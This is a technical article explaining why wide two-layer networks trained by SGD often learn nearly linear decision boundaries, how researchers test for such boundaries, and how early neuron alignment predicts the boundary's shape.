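# Why wide networks trained by SGD can learn nearly linear decision boundaries when the data favour a nonlinear rule

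## What a nearly linear boundary is, and when data favour a nonlinear one

A two-class classifier divides the space of possible inputs into two regions, one for each class, and the surface where they meet is its decision boundary. A linear classifier has a flat boundary, which is a straight line when inputs have two dimensions and a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent when they have more. A neural network can produce boundaries of almost any shape, and adding neurons allows more intricate ones. But stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a standard way of training networks, often leaves a large network with a nearly linear boundary, meaning that some linear classifier would give the same answer on almost every input the data distribution produces. This can happen even when a bent boundary would make fewer errors or pass further from the training points.

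The tendency to learn nearly linear boundaries is one form of simplicity bias, in which training algorithms tend to find simple functions even when complicated ones would fit the data equally well. Most of the exact results about it concern a small model, the two-layer network.

### The network and its training

Let each input x be a list of d numbers and each label y be +1 or −1. A two-layer network computes

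f(x) = a_1 φ(w_1 · x) + … + a_m φ(w_m · x)

and predicts the sign of f(x), so its boundary is the set where f(x) = 0. Each pair (a_k, w_k) is a neuron. The vector w_k sets the direction in input space to which the neuron responds, and a_k sets the size and sign of its contribution. The number of neurons, m, is the width. The function φ is the activation, and without it f would be linear. ReLU is φ(z) = max(z, 0), which turns 3 into 3 and −3 into 0. Leaky ReLU is φ(z) = max(z, αz) with α between 0 and 1; with α = 0.1 it turns −3 into −0.3. The formula has no constant term, but appending a fixed number to every input has the same effect as adding one.

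Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce a loss. Let q = y f(x), which is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss on that example is ln(1 + e^(−q)), which is about 0.69 at q = 0, 0.05 at q = 3 and 3.05 at q = −3. Because the logistic loss never reaches zero, training keeps enlarging the outputs even after every training point is on the correct side. The hinge loss, max(1 − q, 0), is zero once q reaches 1.

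Gradient descent repeats the step θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the average loss over the training set and η is the learning rate. SGD takes the same step but computes the gradient on a small random batch, so 3,000 examples with a batch size of 30 give 100 updates per pass through the data. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), and many proofs use it because its path is continuous and has no batch noise. The weights start at random values, and the initialisation scale is their typical size. For a network of 100 neurons, Sarussi, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *Towards Understanding Learning in Neural Networks with Linear Teachers*, used a standard deviation of 0.001 for small initialisation and 30 for large.

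The word margin can refer to two quantities. The input margin is the shortest distance from a training point to the boundary. The normalised margin is the smallest q in the training set divided by ‖θ‖². We divide by ‖θ‖² because doubling every weight in both layers multiplies f by four without moving the boundary. If the output weights a_k stay fixed, the right divisor is the length of the remaining weights, not its square. For a linear classifier f(x) = w · x, the smallest q divided by ‖w‖ equals the input margin, but for a network the two margins can differ.

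Implicit bias is the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well, even without a penalty term. Put one positive point at (1, 0) and one negative point at (−1, 0). Every line through the origin except the horizontal one separates them, but gradient descent on a linear model with logistic loss turns the boundary towards the vertical line, which has the largest margin. Soudry and colleagues proved the general result for linear models in 2018, and Lyu, Wang and colleagues studied the harder case of networks in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021).

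### A flat boundary can go with a bent output

A linear boundary is a weaker property than a linear function. Take two leaky ReLU neurons with different weight vectors w and u and output weights +1 and −1, so that f(x) = φ(w · x) − φ(u · x). The boundary is where φ(w · x) = φ(u · x). Because leaky ReLU is strictly increasing, this happens only where w · x = u · x, which is the hyperplane (w − u) · x = 0.

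The network's output can be nonlinear even when its decision boundary is linear. With w = (1, 1), u = (−1, 1) and α = 0.1, the boundary is the vertical axis. The output rises from 1.1 to 2 between (1, 0) and (1, 3), then stays at 2 between (1, 3) and (1, 6). A linear function would have risen by the same amount over both steps. Sarussi and colleagues illustrate the same contrast with a plot of a two-neuron network.

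The argument holds for a network of any width m if all the neurons with positive output weights point in one direction and all those with negative output weights point in another, because the sum then reduces to a two-neuron network. It fails for plain ReLU, which is zero for negative z. In the example above, f would be exactly zero throughout the wedge where both neurons are off.

### When a bent boundary would be better

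Data can favour a nonlinear rule in three senses. In the margin case, a plane separates the classes, but a nonlinear boundary can stay farther from the nearest data points. In the accuracy case, a plane classifies well, but the Bayes rule (the classifier with the lowest possible error on the distribution) is nonlinear and more accurate. In the XOR (exclusive-or) case, a plane through the origin does no better than random guessing. Researchers have documented nearly linear boundaries in the margin and accuracy cases, while SGD can learn the nonlinear rule in the XOR case.

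In an example of the margin case, the positive points lie in two horizontal rows, at heights 1 and −1, which start 0.05 to the right of the vertical axis and run rightwards. The negative points lie in one row at height 0, which starts 0.05 to the left of the axis and runs leftwards. The vertical axis separates the classes with an input margin of 0.05. An arrowhead-shaped boundary, x₁/10 + |x₂| = 1/2, also separates them, with a margin of about 0.5. For a layout of this shape, Lyu and colleagues showed that gradient flow from sufficiently small weights ends at the straight boundary if there are enough positive points and they are much closer to the axis than the negative ones. Gradient descent also ended there in their numerical run, which started from a thousandth of a common initialisation scale.

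The same authors proved that this can happen beyond that layout, which may look contrived. Adding three well-chosen points to any linearly separable dataset can create a case where training still ends at a plane even though a nonlinear boundary has a larger margin. The conflict disappears when every x in the training set comes with a −x of the opposite label, because the leaky ReLU network with the largest normalised margin is then itself linear.

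*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) shows the margin case in higher dimensions. In its data, a single cut along one coordinate separated the classes. Along each of the others, the classes alternated in five bands, so a rule using one of those coordinates needed four cuts. Every coordinate was perfectly predictive. Even with 249 banded coordinates, a network of 2,000 neurons relied only on the coordinate that needed a single cut. *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary* (2023) describes a similar outcome with one simple and one complex feature. Normal initialisation gave a more linear boundary with a narrow margin, while a second setting gave a wider margin, which shows that the network could represent a wider-margin boundary than the one it learned from normal initialisation.

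For data to favour a nonlinear boundary on accuracy, the classes must overlap. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses three round Gaussian clusters. In one setting, the two positive clusters are centred at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3), the negative cluster is centred at (−0.375, 0), and the standard deviation is 0.1 in each direction. The Bayes boundary is a rounded V that opens to the left around the negative cluster, close to the two half-lines 2x₁ + |x₂| = 0. By direct calculation, the vertical axis misclassifies about 0.6% of points and the V about 0.06%. Gradient descent on a ReLU network of 100 neurons, starting from small weights, learned the vertical axis as its boundary. Adam, an optimiser that rescales each coordinate of the gradient, learned a bent boundary with the same architecture.

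Here the plane loses little accuracy. In a run with 5,000 training points and wider clusters, Adam's test accuracy was only 0.32% higher. The gap was much larger in an experiment by Shah and colleagues. They blurred the single-cut coordinate so that the best cut on it was right 95% of the time, while the other coordinates, now with seven bands each, remained perfectly predictive. Networks of 100 to 300 neurons per layer reached about 95% test accuracy where 100% was possible, even after a search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay. When the researchers removed the blurred coordinate, the same architectures reached 100%, so they could learn the bands when no fairly accurate plane was available.

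No plane separates the classes in XOR data. In two dimensions, the positive points are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the negative points are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Opposite corners share a label, but a line through the origin puts them on opposite sides, so it gets exactly one of each pair right. A shifted line can cut off one corner and get three of the four points right. Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that SGD can solve a high-dimensional version, where the label depends only on the product of two of the d coordinates. The proof uses an ordinary ReLU network with logistic loss, minibatches and training of both layers. The number of samples needed grows only slightly faster than d. SGD therefore does not always end at a plane, even for two-layer networks.

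### Why the outcome matters

A bias towards nearly linear boundaries helps when the true rule is a plane, because it rules out the many networks that fit the training set perfectly but do badly on new data. Such networks exist because large networks can fit even meaningless labels. *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (Brutzkus, Globerson and colleagues, 2017) gives a formula by which eight neurons are enough to fit almost any 3,000 points in 784 dimensions, whatever their labels.

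The same paper contains the first proof that SGD avoids such solutions. The network has leaky ReLU neurons and fixed output weights, and SGD trains the first layer with hinge loss, one example at a time. Suppose a vector s satisfies y(s · x) ≥ 1 on all the data, so that every point lies at least 1/‖s‖ from a separating plane. Compare the network's weights with an ideal arrangement in which every positive neuron equals s and every negative neuron equals −s. Each update raises the inner product with this ideal by at least a fixed amount, while the length of the weight vector grows no faster than the square root of the number of updates. An inner product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so the updates must stop. With suitably scaled output weights, and leaving aside the contribution of the starting weights, their number is at most

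t = (‖s‖²/α²)(1 + 2/η).

The final network depends only on the starting weights and at most t training examples, where t does not depend on the network's width. A standard compression argument therefore bounds the test error at roughly t log(n)/n for n training examples. In an experiment on 3,000 images of handwritten 3s and 5s, networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden neurons all fitted the training set and generalised well.

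A nearly linear boundary causes problems when the true rule is nonlinear, or when the simple rule stops holding. If the boundary lies close to the data, a small perturbation can change the prediction. In the banded dataset of Shah and colleagues, a classifier that used every coordinate would have a margin growing like √d, whereas a network relying on one coordinate fails under a perturbation whose size does not grow with d. They also stacked pictures of digits above pictures of cars and trucks, so that either half predicted the label. Standard image networks used only the digits, and shuffling the vehicle halves between images left their outputs essentially unchanged. This result concerns simple features more broadly and does not show that the boundary is nearly linear, but such a network similarly fails if the digits stop matching the label.

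Whether simplicity bias helps on balance depends on the task. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) examines its role separately for different types of image task. Vasudeva and colleagues note that it can improve accuracy on data like the training data.

### From overfitting to the present question

The 2017 proof shows that the neurons correlate with the separating direction, but, as Lyu and colleagues point out, this does not make the classifier linear. In 2020, Shah and colleagues examined the drawbacks of favouring simple boundaries. A year later, Sarussi and colleagues proved that tightly clustered neurons imply an approximately linear boundary, and Lyu and colleagues followed gradient flow from its start to a linear classifier on symmetric data. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*,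 proved that gradient flow ends at a linear boundary when the training points are nearly at right angles to one another, as is common in high dimensions. Vasudeva and colleagues then showed that, for overlapping classes, the choice of optimiser can determine whether the learned boundary is linear. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predicted that networks move from simple shortcuts to complex features as training data accumulate, once the better fit outweighs the extra description length of a more complicated rule. They found that pattern on a semi-synthetic benchmark. The original concern was that a large network would overfit data that a plane could separate. The question now is which combinations of data and training choices produce a linear boundary when the network could have learned a better one.

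## How to test whether a trained network's boundary is nearly linear

A plot of the network's predictions shows whether its boundary is straight when the data have two input features. With 50 or 2,000 features, a plot shows only a slice of the input space, so researchers infer the boundary's shape from the network's predictions at chosen points. The common tests measure different properties, so a network can look linear on one test but not on another.

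### Agreement with a linear model

The most direct test is to fit a linear classifier to the network's predicted labels on the training inputs, then measure how often the two agree on held-out inputs. The fitted classifier may not be the best linear match to the network, so the measured agreement is a lower bound on the best agreement a linear classifier could reach.

Researchers also often fit the linear classifier to the true labels. Vasudeva and colleagues, for example, compared their SGD and Adam networks with a linear model trained this way. This comparison tests something slightly different, because a network with a perfectly flat boundary can still disagree with the linear model if the two boundaries have different orientations.

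Raw agreement means little without a baseline. When there are two classes, two classifiers disagree on an input only if exactly one of them is wrong. If each is wrong on 5% of inputs, they disagree on at most 10%, so they agree on at least 90% whatever the shapes of their boundaries. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares vision models with people, gives the agreement to expect if two classifiers with accuracies m and p make their errors independently:

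c_exp = mp + (1 − m)(1 − p).

At 95% accuracy each, this is 0.905. A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, measures how far the observed agreement c_obs exceeds it:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Kappa is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. For two classifiers that are each 95% accurate, 91% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.05, while 97% gives 0.68. The expected agreement should be computed from how often each classifier is right, as above, and not from how often it predicts each class. With balanced classes, using the prediction rates would set chance agreement at 50%, and two 95%-accurate classifiers with unrelated errors would score 0.81.

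In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) interpret kappa for two equally accurate classifiers as the probability that one copies the other's response instead of responding independently. Kappa is harder to interpret when their accuracies differ. If the network is right 99% of the time and the linear model 95%, they can agree on at most 96% of inputs, which caps kappa at about 0.32. If exactly one classifier is perfect, kappa is zero, and if both are perfect, it is undefined. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) also concludes that kappa corrects for accuracy but still depends on it.

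Small test sets make the estimate of kappa noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, its 95% confidence interval still spanned about 0.2 with 400 test inputs. They recommend bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a new test set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, and recomputing kappa each time to see how much it varies.

When a plane separates the classes perfectly, a test has to use inputs from the gaps between the data points, where a bent boundary and a flat one can differ in ways that matter for the margin. Both can classify every held-out point correctly, so a larger test set does not help. Strictly, every perfect classifier on such data has a nearly linear boundary, because the definition concerns only inputs that the distribution produces. Vasudeva and colleagues used a similar test on images of digits with a coloured patch in one corner. During training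 the patch colour matched the class. In the test images they swapped the colours, so that a model relying on the patch and one relying on the digit would give different answers.

### How much of the performance a linear classifier explains

In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) measured how much of a network's success could be explained by a linear classifier, and tracked this through training. Agreement, by contrast, treats all predictions alike.

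Their measure uses mutual information. Let Y be the true label, F the network's prediction and L the linear classifier's prediction. I(F;Y) is the number of bits that F provides about Y. For two balanced classes it is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. I(F;Y|L) is the number of bits that F still adds for someone who already knows L. The difference is the performance correlation,

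μ = I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L),

and μ / I(F;Y) is the share of the network's performance that the linear classifier explains. All three variables take only two values, so the frequencies of their eight combinations on a test set are enough to estimate it.

The researchers trained convolutional networks on three image tasks and a fully connected network on a synthetic one, using SGD without regularisation. They compared the linear classifier with a null classifier of the same accuracy whose errors were random. The table gives the shares at the moment the network first performed as well as the linear classifier.

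| Task | Accuracy of best linear classifier | Share explained by linear classifier | Share explained by null classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0–4 against 5–9 | 87% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Photographs, animals against objects | 75% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Photographs, first five classes against last five | 58% | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Plane plus a sine wave, 100 dimensions | 80% | 0.74 | 0.27 |

(The paper's main text attaches 0.80 and 0.31 to the third task, but its appendix gives the figures above. By direct calculation, a 58% classifier with random errors would explain about 0.03, which supports the appendix.)

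The linear classifier explained much more than the null classifier on every task, so early learning favoured linear rules specifically rather than any moderately accurate rule. The contrast is weakest on tasks where a linear classifier is accurate. If two classifiers were each 95% accurate and made independent errors, the share explained by the null classifier would already be about 0.77.

Later in training, the networks became more accurate than the linear classifier, but the part of their performance that the classifier explained stayed roughly constant. This held even when training continued until the networks fitted every training example. On the third task, an 18-layer network ended above 90% accuracy, while the best linear classifier reached 58%. So a network that is almost linear early in training can be far from linear by the end.

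Nakkiran and colleagues do not claim that the early boundary is linear. In their example, they trained a network on data that varied along essentially one direction, with labels from a linear rule and 10% label noise. After a few hundred steps, a linear classifier predicted the network's answers well, but the network's boundary was very nonlinear outside the region of the training data.

The share of a network's performance that a linear classifier explains can also overstate how closely their boundaries match. If a network copies a linear classifier but flips 30% of its answers at random, the flips carry no information about the label, so the linear classifier explains all of the network's performance. Yet the two agree on only 70% of inputs. It is safer to report the share together with the fraction of inputs on which the two agree.

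### Looking between the data points

If the boundary is flat, the straight segment between any two inputs that the network puts in the same class never crosses it, which is easy to check.

The layout from the previous section has two rows of positive points and one row of negative points. The segment from (0.05, 1) to (0.05, −1) joins two positive points and stays to the right of the vertical axis. A network with that axis as its boundary would classify the whole segment as positive, while a network with the arrowhead boundary would switch to negative and back again. Predictions along the segment therefore distinguish two networks that can't be distinguished by held-out accuracy or agreement.

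If the predicted class switches twice along even one segment, the boundary is not flat. Many segments without a double switch are good evidence, though not proof, that the boundary is flat in the region they cover. However, the inputs along a segment may be unnatural. For example, the midpoint between two photographs is a double exposure, and how a network classifies it may not matter.

Several measures use the same kind of segment but track the network's output instead of its class. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, draw two data points x₁ and x₂, sample the output at points αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂ with α between 0 and 1, and fit a polynomial in α. They build the polynomial from standard components of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on, with coefficients c₀, c₁, c₂. The normalised effective degree is

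(0·|c₀| + 1·|c₁| + 2·|c₂| + …) / (|c₀| + |c₁| + |c₂| + …),

averaged over many pairs. A linear output has only the components of degree 0 and 1, so it scores at most 1. Across 27 training configurations of an image network, effective degree tracked the gap between training and test accuracy more closely than measures based on the curvature of the loss. But it describes the output and not the boundary. The two-neuron network of the previous section has a bent output and a perfectly flat boundary, so a score above 1 does not show that the boundary bends.

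An older measure, used in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), adds up all the changes in the output along the segment. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* criticises it because a simple function with large outputs can score as high as a complex one. For example, doubling every output doubles the total without moving the boundary.

*A Modern Look* proposes an alternative that applies only to images. A Fourier transform splits each image into a low-frequency band, which carries gradual changes in brightness and colour, a middle band, and a high-frequency band, which carries fine detail. The procedure moves one image towards another in a single band, with the other bands unchanged, and measures sensitivity to that band by adding up the changes in the network's output relative to the distance moved. The measure is the ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency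 sensitivity, which cancels the overall size of the outputs. A higher ratio indicates a stronger simplicity bias.

The researchers tried this on CLIP models, which learn to match images with text. They made the activation function of one fine-tuned model progressively smoother, which should push it towards simpler functions. The ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42, while the older measure stayed between 0.31 and 0.32. In a deeper model the ratio also rose overall, from 0.57 to 1.34, but it dipped partway, which the researchers said might be due to numerical instability.

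The ratio is useful for comparing versions of an image model, but it does not test whether a boundary is flat. A linear classifier whose weights form a fine checkerboard responds only to high frequencies, even though its boundary is flat. A rule that accepts only images of medium brightness responds only to low frequencies, but it needs two brightness thresholds, so a single flat boundary cannot represent it.

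### Shuffling features

If the candidate features are known in advance, one can test directly which ones the network uses. Shah and colleagues do this with a procedure they call randomisation. They choose a set of coordinates S and, in each test example, replace the values in S with those of another example drawn at random, keeping the label and all other coordinates. They then do the same with every coordinate outside S, this time keeping those in S.

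If the classes are balanced, and accuracy falls to 50% when S is shuffled but stays the same when everything else is shuffled, the network relies on S alone. Shah and colleagues also compared the outputs before and after shuffling, which is a stricter check because an output can change a lot without changing sign. The second shuffle needs to cover all the remaining coordinates together, because shuffling only one would barely affect a network that averages over 50 of them.

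Shuffling shows which features a network uses, but not the shape of its boundary. In one of Shah and colleagues' datasets, the classes alternate in five bands along one coordinate and in seven along others. Networks trained on it relied only on the five-band coordinate, so they looked fully selective, even though they needed four cuts to separate the bands. The test is evidence of a nearly linear boundary only when the best rule using only S is a single cut.

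A test of the boundary can also miss what a network has learned internally. Vasudeva and colleagues trained networks with SGD on Shah and colleagues' stacked images, in which the digit matched the label 95% of the time and the vehicle always did. The networks classified only 0.81% of the worst-performing group of test images correctly. When the researchers retrained just the last layer on data in which digits and vehicles disagreed as often as they agreed, accuracy on that group rose to 71%. The earlier layers had learned a lot about the vehicles that the original last layer did not use.

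### The experiments of Shah and colleagues

Shah and colleagues built their data from one-coordinate blocks so that they knew the best rule for each feature. In a linear block, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1. A slab block has the alternating bands described in the previous section. With three slabs, for instance, the negative examples are in the middle and the positive examples are on both sides. The researchers define a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of linear pieces a boundary needs to make the best use of that feature.

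Their main dataset has one linear coordinate and 49 five-slab coordinates. They rotated the data at random, so that no raw input corresponded to a single feature, and trained on 50,000 examples. They scored the networks by AUC, which measures how well the outputs rank positive examples above negative ones. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a random one has an AUC of about 0.5.

In fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, shuffling the 49 slab coordinates left AUC at 1.0, and shuffling the linear coordinate reduced it to between 0.49 and 0.51. The network of 2,000 neurons trained on data with 249 slab coordinates gave the same result. The researchers also proved a version of this for a simplified dataset.

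The preference persisted with four activation functions, with dropout (which switches off random neurons during training), and with initial weights multiplied by factors from 0.1 to 10. It persisted even when the data had only one slab coordinate. Adam and RMSProp, a related optimiser, gave the same result as SGD. But on the Gaussian clusters of Vasudeva and colleagues, networks trained with Adam learned a nonlinear boundary, so the benefit of switching optimiser depends on the data.

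A network that had already learned the slabs still relied on them to some extent after further training with the linear coordinate present. But it also began to use the linear coordinate, although this was unnecessary.

The stacked pictures, which paired a handwritten 0 with a car and a handwritten 1 with a truck, gave a similar result. Four standard image networks had an AUC of 1.0 when the researchers shuffled the vehicle halves and about 0.5 when they shuffled the digit halves. One of the four architectures reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicle halves alone, so the vehicles were also informative about the label. Two other pairings of digits and objects gave the same pattern.

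In the experiment where the preference lowered accuracy, the researchers placed 10% of examples at random in the strip where the linear coordinate is between −0.1 and 0.1, and within that strip the coordinate carries no information about the class. A single cut on the coordinate classifies half of those examples correctly, so its overall accuracy is 95%.

The best networks with one or two hidden layers reached between 94.0% and 94.9% test accuracy. Shuffling the blurred coordinate reduced their accuracy to about 50%. The search covered 180 combinations of learning rate (0.001 to 0.3), batch size (4 to 256), momentum and weight decay, with up to 10 million updates each. The researchers note that another variant of SGD could still succeed.

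The networks that learned the slabs after the blurred coordinate was removed had the same 40,000 training examples, so a shortage of data does not explain the failure.

The networks' training accuracies were between 98.4% and 99.9%, higher than a single cut on the blurred coordinate can achieve, so their boundaries must have bent around individual training points inside the strip. These bends did not improve accuracy on new data, so the networks combined a nearly linear general rule with some memorisation. A test on the training set would have made them look more nonlinear than they were on new data.

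Averaging several networks did not help either. In a noisier version, where the best single cut was 75% accurate, ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75% because every network relied on the same coordinate and made the same mistakes.

### From constructed to natural data

Shah and colleagues conjecture that the same problems arise more widely, and say that extreme simplicity bias could explain some failures of networks trained on real data. But in their datasets, the features are independent of each other given the label, and one feature is far simpler than the rest and almost or entirely sufficient to predict the label. Natural images rarely have such a feature or come with a list of features to shuffle.

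Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, adapted the shuffling test to data without known features. They look for a small set of directions in input space that determines the network's answer. To test a candidate set, they combine two examples into one input, taking the component along those directions from the first example and everything else from the second. If the network relies only on those directions, it should classify the combined input the same way as the first example.

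On a two-class set of photographs, a network's accuracy fell only from 93.1% to 89.9% when everything except the component along a single direction came from another image, but it fell to 49.5% when only that component did. On photographs of land birds and waterbirds, keeping three directions gave 91.5% accuracy, compared with 91.9% originally. A second network, trained on what remained after removing those directions, was still highly accurate, so the first had left useful information unused.

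This is the best evidence here that the pattern extends to natural images, but it is weaker than the synthetic results in two respects. First, swapping the other directions changed the outputs by roughly a quarter to a third, whereas it hardly changed the outputs of Shah and colleagues' networks. Second, the inputs were 2,048 features from a large pretrained network, rather than pixels. The researchers kept that network fixed and trained a small network of 100 neurons on top. A boundary that is flat in those features can be strongly curved in pixels. Dependence on one direction also does not guarantee a single cut, for the same reason as with the five-band coordinate.

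Morwani and colleagues identified the directions that determined the network's predictions by finding where the first-layer weights were largest. This worked when the neurons' weight vectors changed direction substantially during training. When the initialisation was one from which the weights barely move, they showed no such pattern, but an explicit search still found a few directions that determined the predictions. Tests on the weights alone, such as measuring how tightly the neurons cluster, can therefore miss a simple rule that tests on the predictions would detect.

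A positive result also doesn't show what caused the simplicity. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* cites earlier work on untrained networks in which architecture alone could explain the bias, and ReLU activations seem to be critical. Running the same test on the network before training, and on the same architecture trained with a different method, helps determine whether SGD caused the nearly linear boundary.

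The result of a test may also change with the size of the training set. Marty and colleagues predict that networks move from simple shortcuts to complex features as data accumulate. They expect this to do harm in some cases, because the complex features are themselves unreliable and a smaller dataset would have kept the network from learning them. Shah and colleagues trained their networks on at most 50,000 examples, so their results may not hold for larger datasets.

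## How to predict from the data where the neurons will point first

When a two-layer network starts from small weights, the first phase of training, before the loss has fallen far, explains much of how the network comes to learn a nearly linear boundary. In this phase, called early alignment, the neurons turn towards a few directions that depend on the training data but not on the width. Two opposite directions produce a flat boundary, while three or more usually produce a bent one.

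The neurons first point in the directions where a function G, taken from Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly's *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features* (2018), has its peaks and troughs. G depends only on the data and the activation, so one can work out the early shape of the boundary without training a network.

### How the loss splits into one term per neuron

When all the weights are small, the output f(x) is close to zero on every example. Near zero, the logistic loss is almost a straight line: it is about ln 2 − q/2, where q = y f(x). Averaging this over the n training examples and writing f as a sum over neurons gives

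L ≈ ln 2 − a_1 G(w_1) − … − a_m G(w_m),

where

G(w) = (1/2n) [y_1 φ(w · x_1) + … + y_n φ(w · x_n)].

No term involves two neurons, so each neuron moves as if the others were absent. This stays roughly true while the outputs are small. For example, when the output is 0.1 or −0.1, the slope of the loss is within 5% of its value at zero.

Lyu and colleagues write gradient flow in this phase as

dw_k/dt ≈ a_k ∇G(w_k) and da_k/dt ≈ G(w_k).

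A ReLU neuron is active on an example x if w · x is positive, and ∇G(w) is the sum of y x over the active examples, divided by 2n. A neuron with a positive output weight (a positive neuron) therefore moves towards the positive examples on which it is active and away from the negative ones. A negative neuron does the opposite. With leaky ReLU, the sum also includes the inactive examples, with weight α.

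It helps to separate a neuron's direction, u = w/‖w‖, from its length. Suppose that |a| = ‖w‖ at the start, which gradient flow then preserves, and let s be the sign of a, which never changes. Then

du/dt = s [∇G(u) − G(u) u] and d‖w‖/dt = s G(u) ‖w‖.

The first equation shows that a positive neuron turns towards a peak of G on the unit sphere, and a negative neuron turns towards a trough. The second shows that a neuron's length grows exponentially at the rate s G(u), so the neurons at the highest peaks and deepest troughs grow fastest.

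A neuron stops turning when ∇G(u) is parallel to u. You can check a candidate direction by hand by adding up y x over the examples on which a neuron pointing that way is active. Positive neurons can settle there if the sum points in the same direction, and negative neurons can if it points in the opposite direction. A neuron can also settle at right angles to a data point, where the set of active examples changes.

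The first section showed that a leaky ReLU network has a flat boundary when its positive neurons all point in one direction and its negative neurons all point in another. If the two directions are opposite, v and −v, a ReLU network also has a flat boundary, because its output c φ(v · x) − c′ φ(−v · x), with c and c′ positive, is zero only on the plane v · x = 0.

Splitting the activation into a linear part and a symmetric part shows which kind of data leads to this outcome. Since φ(z) = (1 + α)z/2 + (1 − α)|z|/2,

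G(w) = (1 + α)/4 · (μ · w) + (1 − α)/(4n) · [y_1 |w · x_1| + … + y_n |w · x_n|],

where μ is the label-weighted mean, the average of y x over the training set. The first part favours μ for positive neurons and −μ for negative ones. The second part has the same value at w and −w, so it can't favour a direction over its opposite. The linear part alone leads to a flat boundary, and the symmetric part is the source of any bend.

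### Symmetric data give two opposite directions

Suppose that every x in the training set comes with a −x of the opposite label, as in the symmetric datasets of Lyu and colleagues. In each pair, the two terms y |w · x| cancel, so only the linear part of G remains:

G(w) = (1 + α)/4 · (μ · w).

(The paper prints a constant twice as large, which affects the speed of alignment but not the directions.)

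The gradient of G is now the same everywhere, so the equations for a neuron have an exact solution. The part of w at right angles to μ stays constant. The part along μ, together with a, grows like e^(λt), where λ = (1 + α)‖μ‖/4. If the two parts of w start at equal size and the part along μ grows a thousandfold, the neuron ends up within 0.06 degrees of the line through μ. Small starting weights allow this growth to happen before the outputs become large.

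A neuron turns towards μ if a + w · μ/‖μ‖ is positive at the start, and towards −μ if it is negative. With random weights, each direction has probability 1/2. All m neurons turn the same way with probability 2^−(m−1), which is 1 in 512 for ten neurons. The theorem of Lyu and colleagues assumes that at least one neuron turns each way, so it applies with probability 1 − 2^−(m−1).

For example, if the positive points are at (2, 1) and (1, −3) and the negative points are at (−2, −1) and (−1, 3), the label-weighted mean is (1.5, −1). This vector points 34 degrees below the horizontal, so the neurons first line up with it or directly opposite. The normal to the plane with the largest margin points only 14 degrees below the horizontal. Gradient flow from sufficiently small weights reaches that plane in a later phase, so early alignment makes the boundary flat in this case but does not fix its final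 angle.

The calculation of G also holds for plain ReLU, where α = 0. The proof about the end of training covers only leaky ReLU.

### XOR data give four directions

Now put one positive example at each of (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and one negative example at each of (0, 1) and (0, −1). This is the XOR square from the first section, turned by 45 degrees and rescaled. The label-weighted mean is zero, so the linear part of G vanishes. For ReLU,

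G(w) = (|w₁| − |w₂|)/8.

On the unit circle, G has peaks of 1/8 at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and troughs of −1/8 at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Positive neurons turn towards the peak on their side of the vertical axis, and negative neurons turn towards the trough on their side of the horizontal axis. If the four resulting groups have equal total weight, the network computes a multiple of |x₁| − |x₂|. Its boundary is the two diagonals, which classifies all four points correctly. Leaky ReLU gives the same four directions but multiplies G by 1 − α, so alignment is slower.

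*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) extends this result from four points to four tight, symmetric clusters in any odd number of dimensions. Tsoy and Konstantinov proved that |G| still has exactly four extreme directions. A random neuron has the right sign for a given direction half the time and starts on the right side half the time, so it reaches that direction with probability about 1/4. A network of m neurons covers all four directions with probability at least roughly 1 − 4(3/4)^m, which is about 99% for 20 neurons.

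They also trained a ReLU network of 4,096 neurons on clusters of this kind in two dimensions. Almost all the neurons ended up pointing in one of the four predicted directions, and the few others had smaller weights. In a second experiment, the lines through the positive and negative clusters were 60 degrees apart instead of 90. The neurons again gathered in four directions: −30, 90, 150 and −90 degrees.

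Neurons need not point at the clusters. If the positive clusters lie at 0 and 180 degrees and the negative ones at 60 and 240 degrees, G is proportional to |cos θ| − |cos(θ − 60°)|, which peaks at −30 and 150 degrees, at right angles to the negative clusters. A neuron pointing at a positive cluster would also respond to a negative one. Turning it 30 degrees away from the negative cluster slightly weakens its response to the positive cluster but removes its response to the centre of the negative one.

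With many irrelevant coordinates, the same process starts more slowly. In the version Glasgow studied, two of the d coordinates determine the label and the others are random signs. At the start, the random coordinates almost entirely determine whether a neuron is active. The two useful coordinates affect this only on the few examples where the random ones nearly cancel, so the push towards a useful direction is proportional to how far the neuron already points that way. The useful component therefore grows exponentially at a rate of about 0.4 per unit of training time (the number of steps times the learning rate). It starts as a tiny share of the neuron's weight, so the growth phase takes time proportional to log d.

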